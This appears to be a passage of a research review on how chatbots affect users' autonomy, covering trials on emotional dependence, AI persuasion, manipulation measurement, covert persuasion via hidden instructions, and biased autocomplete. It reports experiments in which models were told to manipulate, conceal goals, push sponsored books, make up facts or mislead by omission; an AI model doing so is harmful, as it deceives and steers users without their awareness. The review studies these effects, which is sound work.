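With chatbots, the worry is more about emotional dependence than wasted time. Three randomised trials have looked for such dependence, or early signs of it, over days or weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested chatbots that act like friends. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studied chatbots that had some information about their users.

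| Trial | Participants and length | What the researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice; open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship; emotional or political topics; memory of earlier chats or none |
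| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, five days, 15 to 20 minutes a day of relationship advice | A chatbot with no personal information, with summaries of earlier chats, or with a profile based on a questionnaire |

Everyone in these three trials talked to a chatbot, so the trials can show whether one kind of chatbot or conversation creates more dependence than another. They can't show how much dependence chatbots create compared with not using one at all.

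Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They detected no significant effect of the voice or the type of conversation on any of the four. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. An experiment could settle this by randomly giving some people a lower daily limit on chatbot use.

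Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between "wanting", or craving, and "liking", or enjoyment. Drug users sometimes crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. The researchers varied the chatbot's friendliness by adding a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to the language model's internal activity or subtracting it. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, told personal stories and showed an interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal.

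In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendlier versions less engaging and the colder ones more engaging.

The study measured wanting by how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. On average, this sadness was 6 points higher with the friendlier versions. It rose over the month with all versions, but more steeply with the friendlier ones. People who had used the friendlier versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Both liking and attachment were highest with a moderately friendly chatbot. In the researchers' tests, typical models released in 2025 came fairly close to that level of friendliness.

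Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They may have become dependent, or they may just have been sad in the way people often are when a regular activity ends. At the end, 44% said goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate trial where people had talked to it only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. On average, friendlier versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than colder ones.

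Kirk and colleagues then looked at each person's trend over the month. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, which they describe as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person will show this pattern. Together with their reported odds ratio, this implies rates of about 25% for the friendlier version and 21% for the colder one. Some people who used the colder version may really have become attached, but a pattern this common with a chatbot designed to be cold and formal probably also picks up random ups and downs in people's ratings.

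Even a real gap between wanting and liking wouldn't establish a loss of autonomy. In Frankfurt's terms, wanting to talk to the chatbot is a first-order desire, and autonomy depends on whether people want that desire to move them. We can't tell this from whether they feel sad or enjoy the conversations. A runner training for a marathon may enjoy each week less than the last and still fully endorse going out. Chatbot use is less comparable to running if it does people no good, and a month with a friendlier chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the chatbot about 9 points more than those who discussed politics, and their emotional health ended up very slightly worse (by 0.06 SD). These results give users a reason to reconsider the habit, but the researchers would have to ask them whether they want to keep it.

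In the five-day trial, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful with each session, whether or not it knew anything about them. Personalisation also made no difference to their general confidence in their ability to cope. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Those whose chatbot had a profile from the questionnaire remained more comfortable asking experts than those whose chatbot had no information were. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for human advisers. The random assignment is evidence that the profile caused the difference between the groups, but the explanation for it is a guess.

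### What questionnaires can detect

Dependence questionnaires for chatbots resemble older ones for phones and social media. Allcott and colleagues used 16 questions adapted from two such scales. Participants said how often in the past three weeks they had used their phone longer than intended, felt anxious without it, or lost sleep from using it late at night. Each answer scored from 0 for "never" to 1 for "always". Kirk and colleagues asked similar questions about a chatbot, such as whether people wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions and whether they acted on its advice.

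These items measure different things. Using a phone longer than intended is close to a loss of autonomy, because the person departed from their own plan. Feeling anxious without a phone may be reasonable for a father whose child's school might call. Someone who acts on a chatbot's advice may have checked it and found it good. When researchers add such answers together, a person can get a high score without having acted against their own wishes.

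Other questionnaires include direct questions about autonomy. Many draw on self-determination theory, in which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. In this theory, acting autonomously means acting willingly, so someone who gladly follows a friend's advice is autonomous even though the idea wasn't hers. Respondents typically rate how far they agree that they feel free to choose what they do, that their decisions reflect what they really want, or that they do most things because they have to. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, describes research that has used the theory to judge whether technologies support well-being and authentic self-expression.

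Such items are good at detecting pressure that people notice. For example, a delivery driver whose app dictates every turn will probably report it. But the items often miss influence that most people don't notice, like the reordered feeds in the experiment on hostile posts on X, because people can feel free while a system is steering them.

Felt autonomy can also fall when people take more control. Suppose a woman sets a thirty-minute limit on Facebook, and the app locks in the middle of an argument. If surveyed then, she might well report feeling controlled, but the next morning she might be glad of the limit. Researchers who use these scales therefore need to ask more than once, including when people are not using the system.

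People can also be wrong about their own behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how deep and intimate their conversations had been, and the answers didn't differ between the groups. But the number of pieces of personal information in the chat logs rose faster over the five days for people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference. The result was exploratory, though, and the difference in the average count narrowly missed statistical significance. The two measures also don't capture exactly the same thing, because someone can mention many small facts without saying anything intimate.

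### Whose wish is it?

All of these measures depend on which wish researchers take as the standard. The screen-time study treats what people choose in advance as what they truly want, and what they do in the moment as giving in to temptation. Often that seems right, but plans can be less authentic than actions. Many people have heard for years that social media is bad for them. Someone who enjoys an hour of videos after work may say she wants to stop because she thinks a serious person would. On Christman's account, we would then have to ask how she came to have this wish, just as we would for a desire that an app had created.

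Some of the study's results suggest that most participants really did want to use their phones less, as they had said. They kept their limits for weeks after the surveys had ended, and more of them would presumably have dropped the limits by then if they had only been giving a respectable answer. About 58% of those with access to the limits were willing to give up at least some money to keep it. The limits and the bonus also improved people's reports about their phone use two to three times as much among those who had said at the start that they wanted to cut back as among other participants. With limits in place, people wanted to reduce their use by a smaller further amount and thought better of their phones' effect on their lives.

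Guilt could still explain these results, because people also pay for diets out of shame. Researchers could test for this by truthfully telling a random half of participants how little evidence there is that moderate use harms adults like them. If many of them then removed their limits, their wish to use less would have rested on a belief about harm or on other people's disapproval, and researchers could ask them which. People who kept their limits because they wanted the time for something else would be much clearer examples of people whose use conflicts with their own values.

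## One persuasive conversation: changed opinions and changed actions

In a persuasion experiment, researchers instruct a chatbot to change someone's mind and measure how far it succeeds. Feeds and friendly chatbots, by contrast, influence people's opinions only as a side effect, if at all. Persuasion experiments provide strong evidence that AI can shift people's preferences, but it is much harder to tell whether the people who changed their minds lost any autonomy.

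### How the experiments work

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The standard design has five steps:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns them to a treatment group or a control group.
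3. The treatment group talks to a model that has instructions to argue for a particular position. The control group has no persuasive conversation, or chats with a model about something neutral.
4. Everyone answers the same questions again.
5. Researchers subtract the control group's average final answer from the treatment group's.

Researchers subtract the control group's change because answers drift even without persuasion. For example, people who happen to give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. If the treatment group's average rises from 45 to 57 and the control group's from 45 to 47, the effect is 10 points rather than 12. The first answers also make the estimate more precise, because researchers can adjust for where each person started.

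A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. These differences were 3 or 4 points, which implies that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. The standard deviation of such answers is roughly 25 points, so a conversation moved opinions by about 0.4 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of switching on X's algorithm.

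The models persuaded best when instructed to give plenty of facts and evidence, rather than to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used the same design to compare newer models with skilled humans. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models beat them by 4.6 points. Professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the models beat them by 5.9. The models seem to have been more persuasive because they supplied more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed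 and reply length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

### Whether the changes are real

Participants might guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. One way to check for this is to ask them again much later. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants answered again 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

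Hackenburg and colleagues argue that mere politeness is unlikely to produce effects that last for months. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but either politeness or ordinary forgetting could explain the 11 points that disappeared.

Other evidence also suggests that demand effects are small. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a study of over 12,000 participants by Mummolo and Peterson, in which telling people the hypothesis didn't change the results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed some participants the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for. Their opinions moved half as far as other participants' did. If most participants were trying to please the researchers, knowing that position should have made it easier, although some may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist.

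A more serious limitation is that participants are paid for their attention, at about £12 an hour. Few people would otherwise spend ten minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot that is trying to change their mind. Participants in the 2025 experiments averaged seven exchanges when only two were required, so they don't seem to have found it a chore, but they had already set the time aside. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that persuasive conversations rarely arise in ordinary chatbot use. The experiments therefore measure how a persuasive conversation affects someone who has one, but they can't show how much chatbots change public opinion.

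### From opinions to actions

Most persuasion experiments measure only opinions, but autonomy also includes acting on one's judgments. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 14,779 British adults in total. Models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on causes from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

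The researchers then tested whether the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first study had 15 conditions (five models, each with three sets of persuasive instructions), and the second had eight persuasion strategies. For each condition or strategy, they calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

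Thousands of people took part, but these correlations are based on only 15 and 8 data points. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The results are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. They are evidence against a near-perfect correlation, which would let researchers safely measure opinions instead of actions.

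Random error in each data point adds to the problem by pulling the correlation towards zero. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the second study could estimate each strategy's signing rate to within about 3 percentage points either way, but the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart.

Comparing the strategies gives better evidence of a gap between changing opinions and changing actions. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Opinions also moved further in conditions where participants said they had learned more, but signing showed no such pattern. The correlations for opinions were 0.87 and 0.85, which are large enough to stand out even with so few data points.

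The correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so people who signed may still have changed their minds. But opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. This matters for autonomy because a woman who has opposed nuclear weapons for years and signs when a chatbot prompts her is acting on her own values, perhaps more fully than before. A count of signatures does not distinguish her from someone who is not acting on their own values and signs to escape an awkward conversation.

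Beliefs can also change without much effect on actions, which a study that measures only belief would not detect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Three of the four newest models tested raised belief by 16 to 23 points on a 100-point scale. However, the share of participants willing to post in favour of the theory rose by less than 9 percentage points with each model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

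### Persuasion and manipulation

A changed opinion, like the changed vote on the tax measure, can come from learning or from deception. If a chatbot tells a man the true reoffending rates after short and long prison sentences and his support for shorter sentences rises by 10 points, his new opinion is at least as autonomous as his old one. The measured change would be the same 10 points if the chatbot had made up the figures, so it doesn't show whether he learned something or was deceived.

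There is some evidence that AI often moves people towards views they might have reached on their own with more information. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) mentions a finding by Hewitt and others that opinion changes caused by AI tend to point in the same direction as those in deliberative polls. In these polls, citizens answer the same questions before and after receiving balanced information and discussing the issues.

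The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure manipulation separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who were making choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to the same model, this time given a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive, but none to manipulate. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments. Another AI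 model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform.

The cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. In the policy studies, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour. In the investment and supplement studies, the manipulative version was more persuasive on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, although the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

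The amount of opinion change is therefore a poor guide to how much manipulation took place. But the experiment didn't really compare manipulation with rational persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as requiring transparent goals, and both versions of the model concealed theirs. The eight cues also leave out the selective use of true facts, so the second version may have manipulated people in ways the researchers didn't count.

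*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight methods of scoring models. The methods for rational persuasion ranked the models similarly, but the methods for manipulation didn't agree with them or with one another. This result is tentative because it covers only eight methods, but it suggests that manipulation scores don't yet have good construct validity.

### Checking the facts

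Researchers could instead check whether the claims that changed someone's mind were true. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to supply facts, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%.

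The false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims still matter for autonomy, because people don't seem to notice them. In the comparison with experts, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

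Costello and colleagues tested how requiring accuracy affects persuasion. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when it was free to lie, but by only 4.6 points when it was instructed to use accurate arguments. With that instruction, it was still about as good at arguing against the theories, lowering belief by 11 points. Part of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. In conversations where it did, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to lie.

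A model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context, which is called paltering. For example, a model arguing that aircraft spray the public with chemicals could truthfully say that governments have carried out secret tests on their citizens, without ever explaining what aircraft trails are made of. Fact-checking each claim can therefore reveal that an opinion rests on falsehoods, but not confirm that it rests on a fair picture of the evidence.

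### Telling people about the influence

Disclosure is closer to Christman's test, because it lets people consider how a system is influencing them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with 1,500 British adults, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without disclosure and by 13.1 when a label said it was an AI, which almost everyone knew anyway. When participants also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

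In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a general warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with no detectable effect on trust in AI generally.

The half that disappeared wasn't necessarily manipulation, because people who have been warned may discount true claims along with false ones. Someone who dismisses a correct statistic because of who supplied it hasn't clearly gained autonomy. The half that remains may also rest on false claims that people failed to spot. A better experiment would combine a warning with both accurate and misleading arguments. If the warning weakened the misleading arguments much more, disclosure would be a useful way to separate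 manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also told people about the influence afterwards. Their 2,012 participants each chose an e-book, and the researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of people using a search engine that ranked them near the top. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect, as 55.5% still chose one.

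Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Most of those who had kept their book stood by their choice. However, some had chosen unsponsored books and had nothing to object to, and others may have resented the steering but still valued the book at more than a dollar.

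### What people learned

How long a new opinion lasts doesn't show whether it is autonomous, since people forget true facts and can believe a convincing lie for years. It would be more useful to know what they learned. Asking people how much they learned isn't enough, because in the comparison with experts, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. Costello and colleagues' participants even rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

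Researchers could instead test whether participants can explain the evidence for their new opinion, state a good objection to it and judge new claims on the same subject. The last test measures competence, which can stay the same even when beliefs improve. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with a chatbot made people less likely to believe misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at recognising it.

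## Hidden influence: a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks, and biased writing assistants

In most persuasion experiments, a chatbot argues for a position with people who have agreed to discuss it. Hidden influence is a bigger threat to autonomy, because people can't discount an argument they don't recognise as one. A company could instruct its chatbot to slip a political view into conversations about other things, or build the view into software that suggests how to finish a sentence. Researchers have tested both methods. The chatbot hardly changed opinions on average, but the writing software changed them about as much as a chatbot that argues openly does.

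### A chatbot with a private instruction

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a platform similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota as users. Participants could import the preferences their usual chatbot had stored about them. For four weeks everyone used the ordinary version, partly for paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

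The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to use different versions of the chatbot for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was told to use only one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted. For example, a supporter of the policy who asked about taxes might get a reply that mentioned its drawbacks. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

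At the end, participants answered three questions about basic income. Some of those who had used the ordinary chatbot, chosen at random beforehand, then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again. This design compares covert and open persuasion on the same issue in the same population.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
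|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Agreement that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| Agreement that it felt biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.000 to 0.069 SD. The interval for the 1-point shift in support is −1.6 to 3.7 points. The researchers also asked one of the questions weekly throughout the eight weeks. They detected no effect in any of the weekly surveys and saw no sign of one growing over time.

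### How much of the effect was rarity

The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's version of the platform.

They had also picked an issue that gave the chatbot unusually many opportunities to argue. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A chatbot told to change minds about abortion only when the subject arose naturally would hardly ever have had the chance.

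To estimate the effect on people who met the argument, the researchers divided the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD by the difference that assignment made to exposure. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. If only those conversations could change anyone's views, the effect on the people who had them is

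0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD,

which matches the published 0.068 apart from rounding. The divisor is 51 rather than 60 because in some conversations the chatbot mentioned basic income without really arguing the side it was supposed to. If those mentions also moved people, 0.068 is a little too high.

An effect of 0.068 SD is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the argument's rarity explains only part of the gap. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. This is probably because a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

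Timing also exaggerates the open conversation's advantage. The researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas a participant could have read the covert remarks weeks before the survey. Among people who had raised a suitable subject in the 24 hours before answering, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, although the researchers chose this comparison afterwards and warn against treating it as causal. In the earlier persuasion experiments, only about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD, or four times the covert effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned a survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

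A pilot study on the same platform suggests that secrecy did not make the effect small. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. The other half got a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and an undetectable 0.03 SD nine weeks after the pilot.

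The pilot is in some ways more troubling than the main experiment, because the participants had come to the chatbot for information. For about two months afterwards, those who got the slanted version were less inclined to think that scientists consider social media harmful. They could not have known that the chatbot had left out half the evidence on purpose.

### What the users noticed

People who used the covert chatbot for eight weeks were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). Their trust in the platform and the number of messages they sent didn't change detectably. The differences in perceived bias, perceived persuasion and willingness to continue were only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and the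 researchers call these analyses exploratory.

The covert arguments were about a tenth as persuasive as the open conversation and about a tenth as noticeable. Since persuasion and noticeability fell by roughly the same proportion, concealing the arguments didn't help much. These ratios are rough, because the covert effect could be close to zero.

Salvi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their experiment with sponsored e-books. Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. They picked one 61% of the time when a chatbot was told to promote those books, but only 41% of the time when it was also told to hide its intent. Hiding the intent roughly halved the effect and reduced the share of people who reported any bias from 22% to 15%.

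For autonomy, the users' unchanged trust may matter more than their slight suspicion. Noticing some bias protects people only if they then rely on the chatbot less or check what it tells them, and there is little sign that these users did either.

### Suggestions inside one's own sentences

Unlike a chatbot, a writing assistant can introduce an opinion without waiting for the subject to come up, because the user is already writing about it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations of their text, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. The suggestions came from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, and a hidden prompt made it favour one side.

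Participants with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. Laziness could explain this, since the work was paid and the suggestions saved typing, but participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on the task. When a survey afterwards asked for their own opinion, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted towards the assistant's view by 0.22 SD with the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD with the critical one.

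Later experiments by Williams-Ceci and others, including several of the same researchers, found larger shifts. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two studies with 2,582 participants. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in education, and an assistant that favoured testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 points, also on a five-point scale, although the questions were different.

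The second study recorded opinions weeks before the writing task, which gives it a much better baseline. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a biased assistant shifted towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

To test whether the assistant changed opinions simply by telling people things they hadn't considered, the first study gave another group a fixed list of the same arguments to read before writing. The list changed opinions less than the suggestions did. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who ignore suggestions may differ from the control group in other ways.

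So something about writing with the assistant seems to matter, but the experiments weren't designed to show what. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. Or the assistant's points may just be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with such tools evaluate and elaborate on the ideas in front of them instead of searching their memory for ideas.

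If that is how it works, the influence affects autonomy differently from a persuasive argument. A writer who picks between suggestions may remember the result as her own reasoning and so have no reason to question it, whereas someone who reads an argument knows it came from somebody else. People have always shaped their views partly by writing them down. A student who has to defend one side in a school debate may come to believe it, for example, but she knows that her teacher picked the side.

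### Measuring awareness

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. They can't inspect or reject an influence they haven't noticed, so awareness matters in most accounts of manipulation and in Christman's test.

Low awareness is a reason to suspect manipulation, but it isn't proof. People pick up their friends' tastes without noticing, and few of them would mind. Manipulation can also work on someone who notices it. A man whose mother makes him feel guilty for not visiting may know exactly what she is doing and go anyway.

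Awareness is also hard to measure. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said no, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. In the later experiments, about three-quarters of people with an AI assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But the question combines reasonableness with balance, so someone who noticed that the suggestions were reasonable but one-sided might still have agreed.

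Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About 34% of those who shared its opinion said yes, compared with 20% of those who didn't. So the group that was worse at spotting the slant was more likely to report being influenced, though they may have meant this as praise for the assistant.

Some users will suspect any chatbot of bias, so it helps to compare answers with those of people who used a neutral system. Velez and colleagues did this, so the small differences they found are informative. Salvi and colleagues also asked people who reported bias to name the products that the system had favoured. With the openly promotional chatbot, they were right 80% of the time. With an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top, they were right 24% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so these shoppers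 had suspected bias without detecting it.

Even a good comparison of averages doesn't show who was fooled. In the eight-week experiment, average agreement that the chatbot was trying to persuade rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. That could mean that 13 people in every hundred moved up one step, or that about 3 in every hundred went from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The average also doesn't show whether the people who noticed the persuasion were the ones who changed their minds.

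Researchers can check whether people who noticed bias changed less, but this doesn't reliably show whether noticing protects them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with chatbots that were biased to the left, biased to the right or neutral. Participants who recognised the bias were not influenced less than those who didn't. But recognition wasn't randomly assigned. The most slanted conversations were probably the easiest to recognise as biased and also the most persuasive, which could hide a real benefit of noticing.

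Experiments that randomly assign warnings avoid this difficulty, but their results conflict. Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning before an openly persuasive chat roughly halved opinion change. Also telling people which side the model would argue didn't detectably reduce it further. Dolan reports that in the second study of writing assistants, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. With 1,097 people spread over four topics and several groups, the study may have been too small to detect a modest reduction. Or warnings may work by helping people argue back, and someone writing her own sentence may not feel that there is anyone to argue with.

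Telling participants afterwards that the assistant had been biased resembles asking Christman's question. They kept their new opinions, which may mean they accepted the change. But most denied that the assistant had influenced them, and people can't accept or reject a change they don't think happened. To get a meaningful answer, researchers would have to show each person her earlier opinion next to her new one.

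Her memory wouldn't be a good substitute. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the task what they had thought about social media before it, and found that the assistant had shifted those recollections too, by 0.14 SD. People can overlook a change in their views because they misremember what they used to think.

Asking about influence can also create the suspicion it is meant to measure. Someone who has never wondered about her chatbot's motives may start to when a survey asks whether it was trying to persuade her, and researchers can't undo that. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of a chatbot that secretly received data on people's heart rate and pupils, always ran the undisclosed conversations first because participants couldn't become unaware again. Because the order was fixed, the study couldn't treat differences before and after disclosure as effects of awareness.

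In the eight-week experiment, participants answered questions about bias only at the end, which was sensible. But they also answered a question about basic income every week, and some may have connected it with their chatbot's repeated mentions of the policy. The covert arguments may therefore have been easier to notice than they would be in real life.

### How far the small effect generalises

The field experiment is good evidence that one discreet instruction about one policy won't change public opinion much in two months. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues, where people's views are firmer. Their payments and added features also probably gave the chatbot more openings to argue than ordinary use would.

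Other features of the study could have led it to underestimate the effect. The prompt was deliberately restrained, and a less cautious company could have its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, at the risk of discovery. The company could also train the model to be more persuasive or feed it slanted sources. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which was a mild version of the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend with a chatbot, although the effect showed no sign of growing in the weekly surveys.

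The result applies least to tools that people use while they are already thinking about the issue. Somebody who uses a biased assistant to write to her representative about the death penalty will see its opinion in every paragraph. Researchers have tested such assistants only in short online tasks, though, and we don't know whether the shift lasts.

A small average can also occur when a few individuals change a lot. If 2% of people had moved by 1.7 SD and everyone else had not changed, the average would still be 0.034 SD. The people whose views didn't move still spent eight weeks with an assistant that was secretly arguing against their opinions. They may well have a complaint, but it would be about how the company treated them rather than about lost autonomy.

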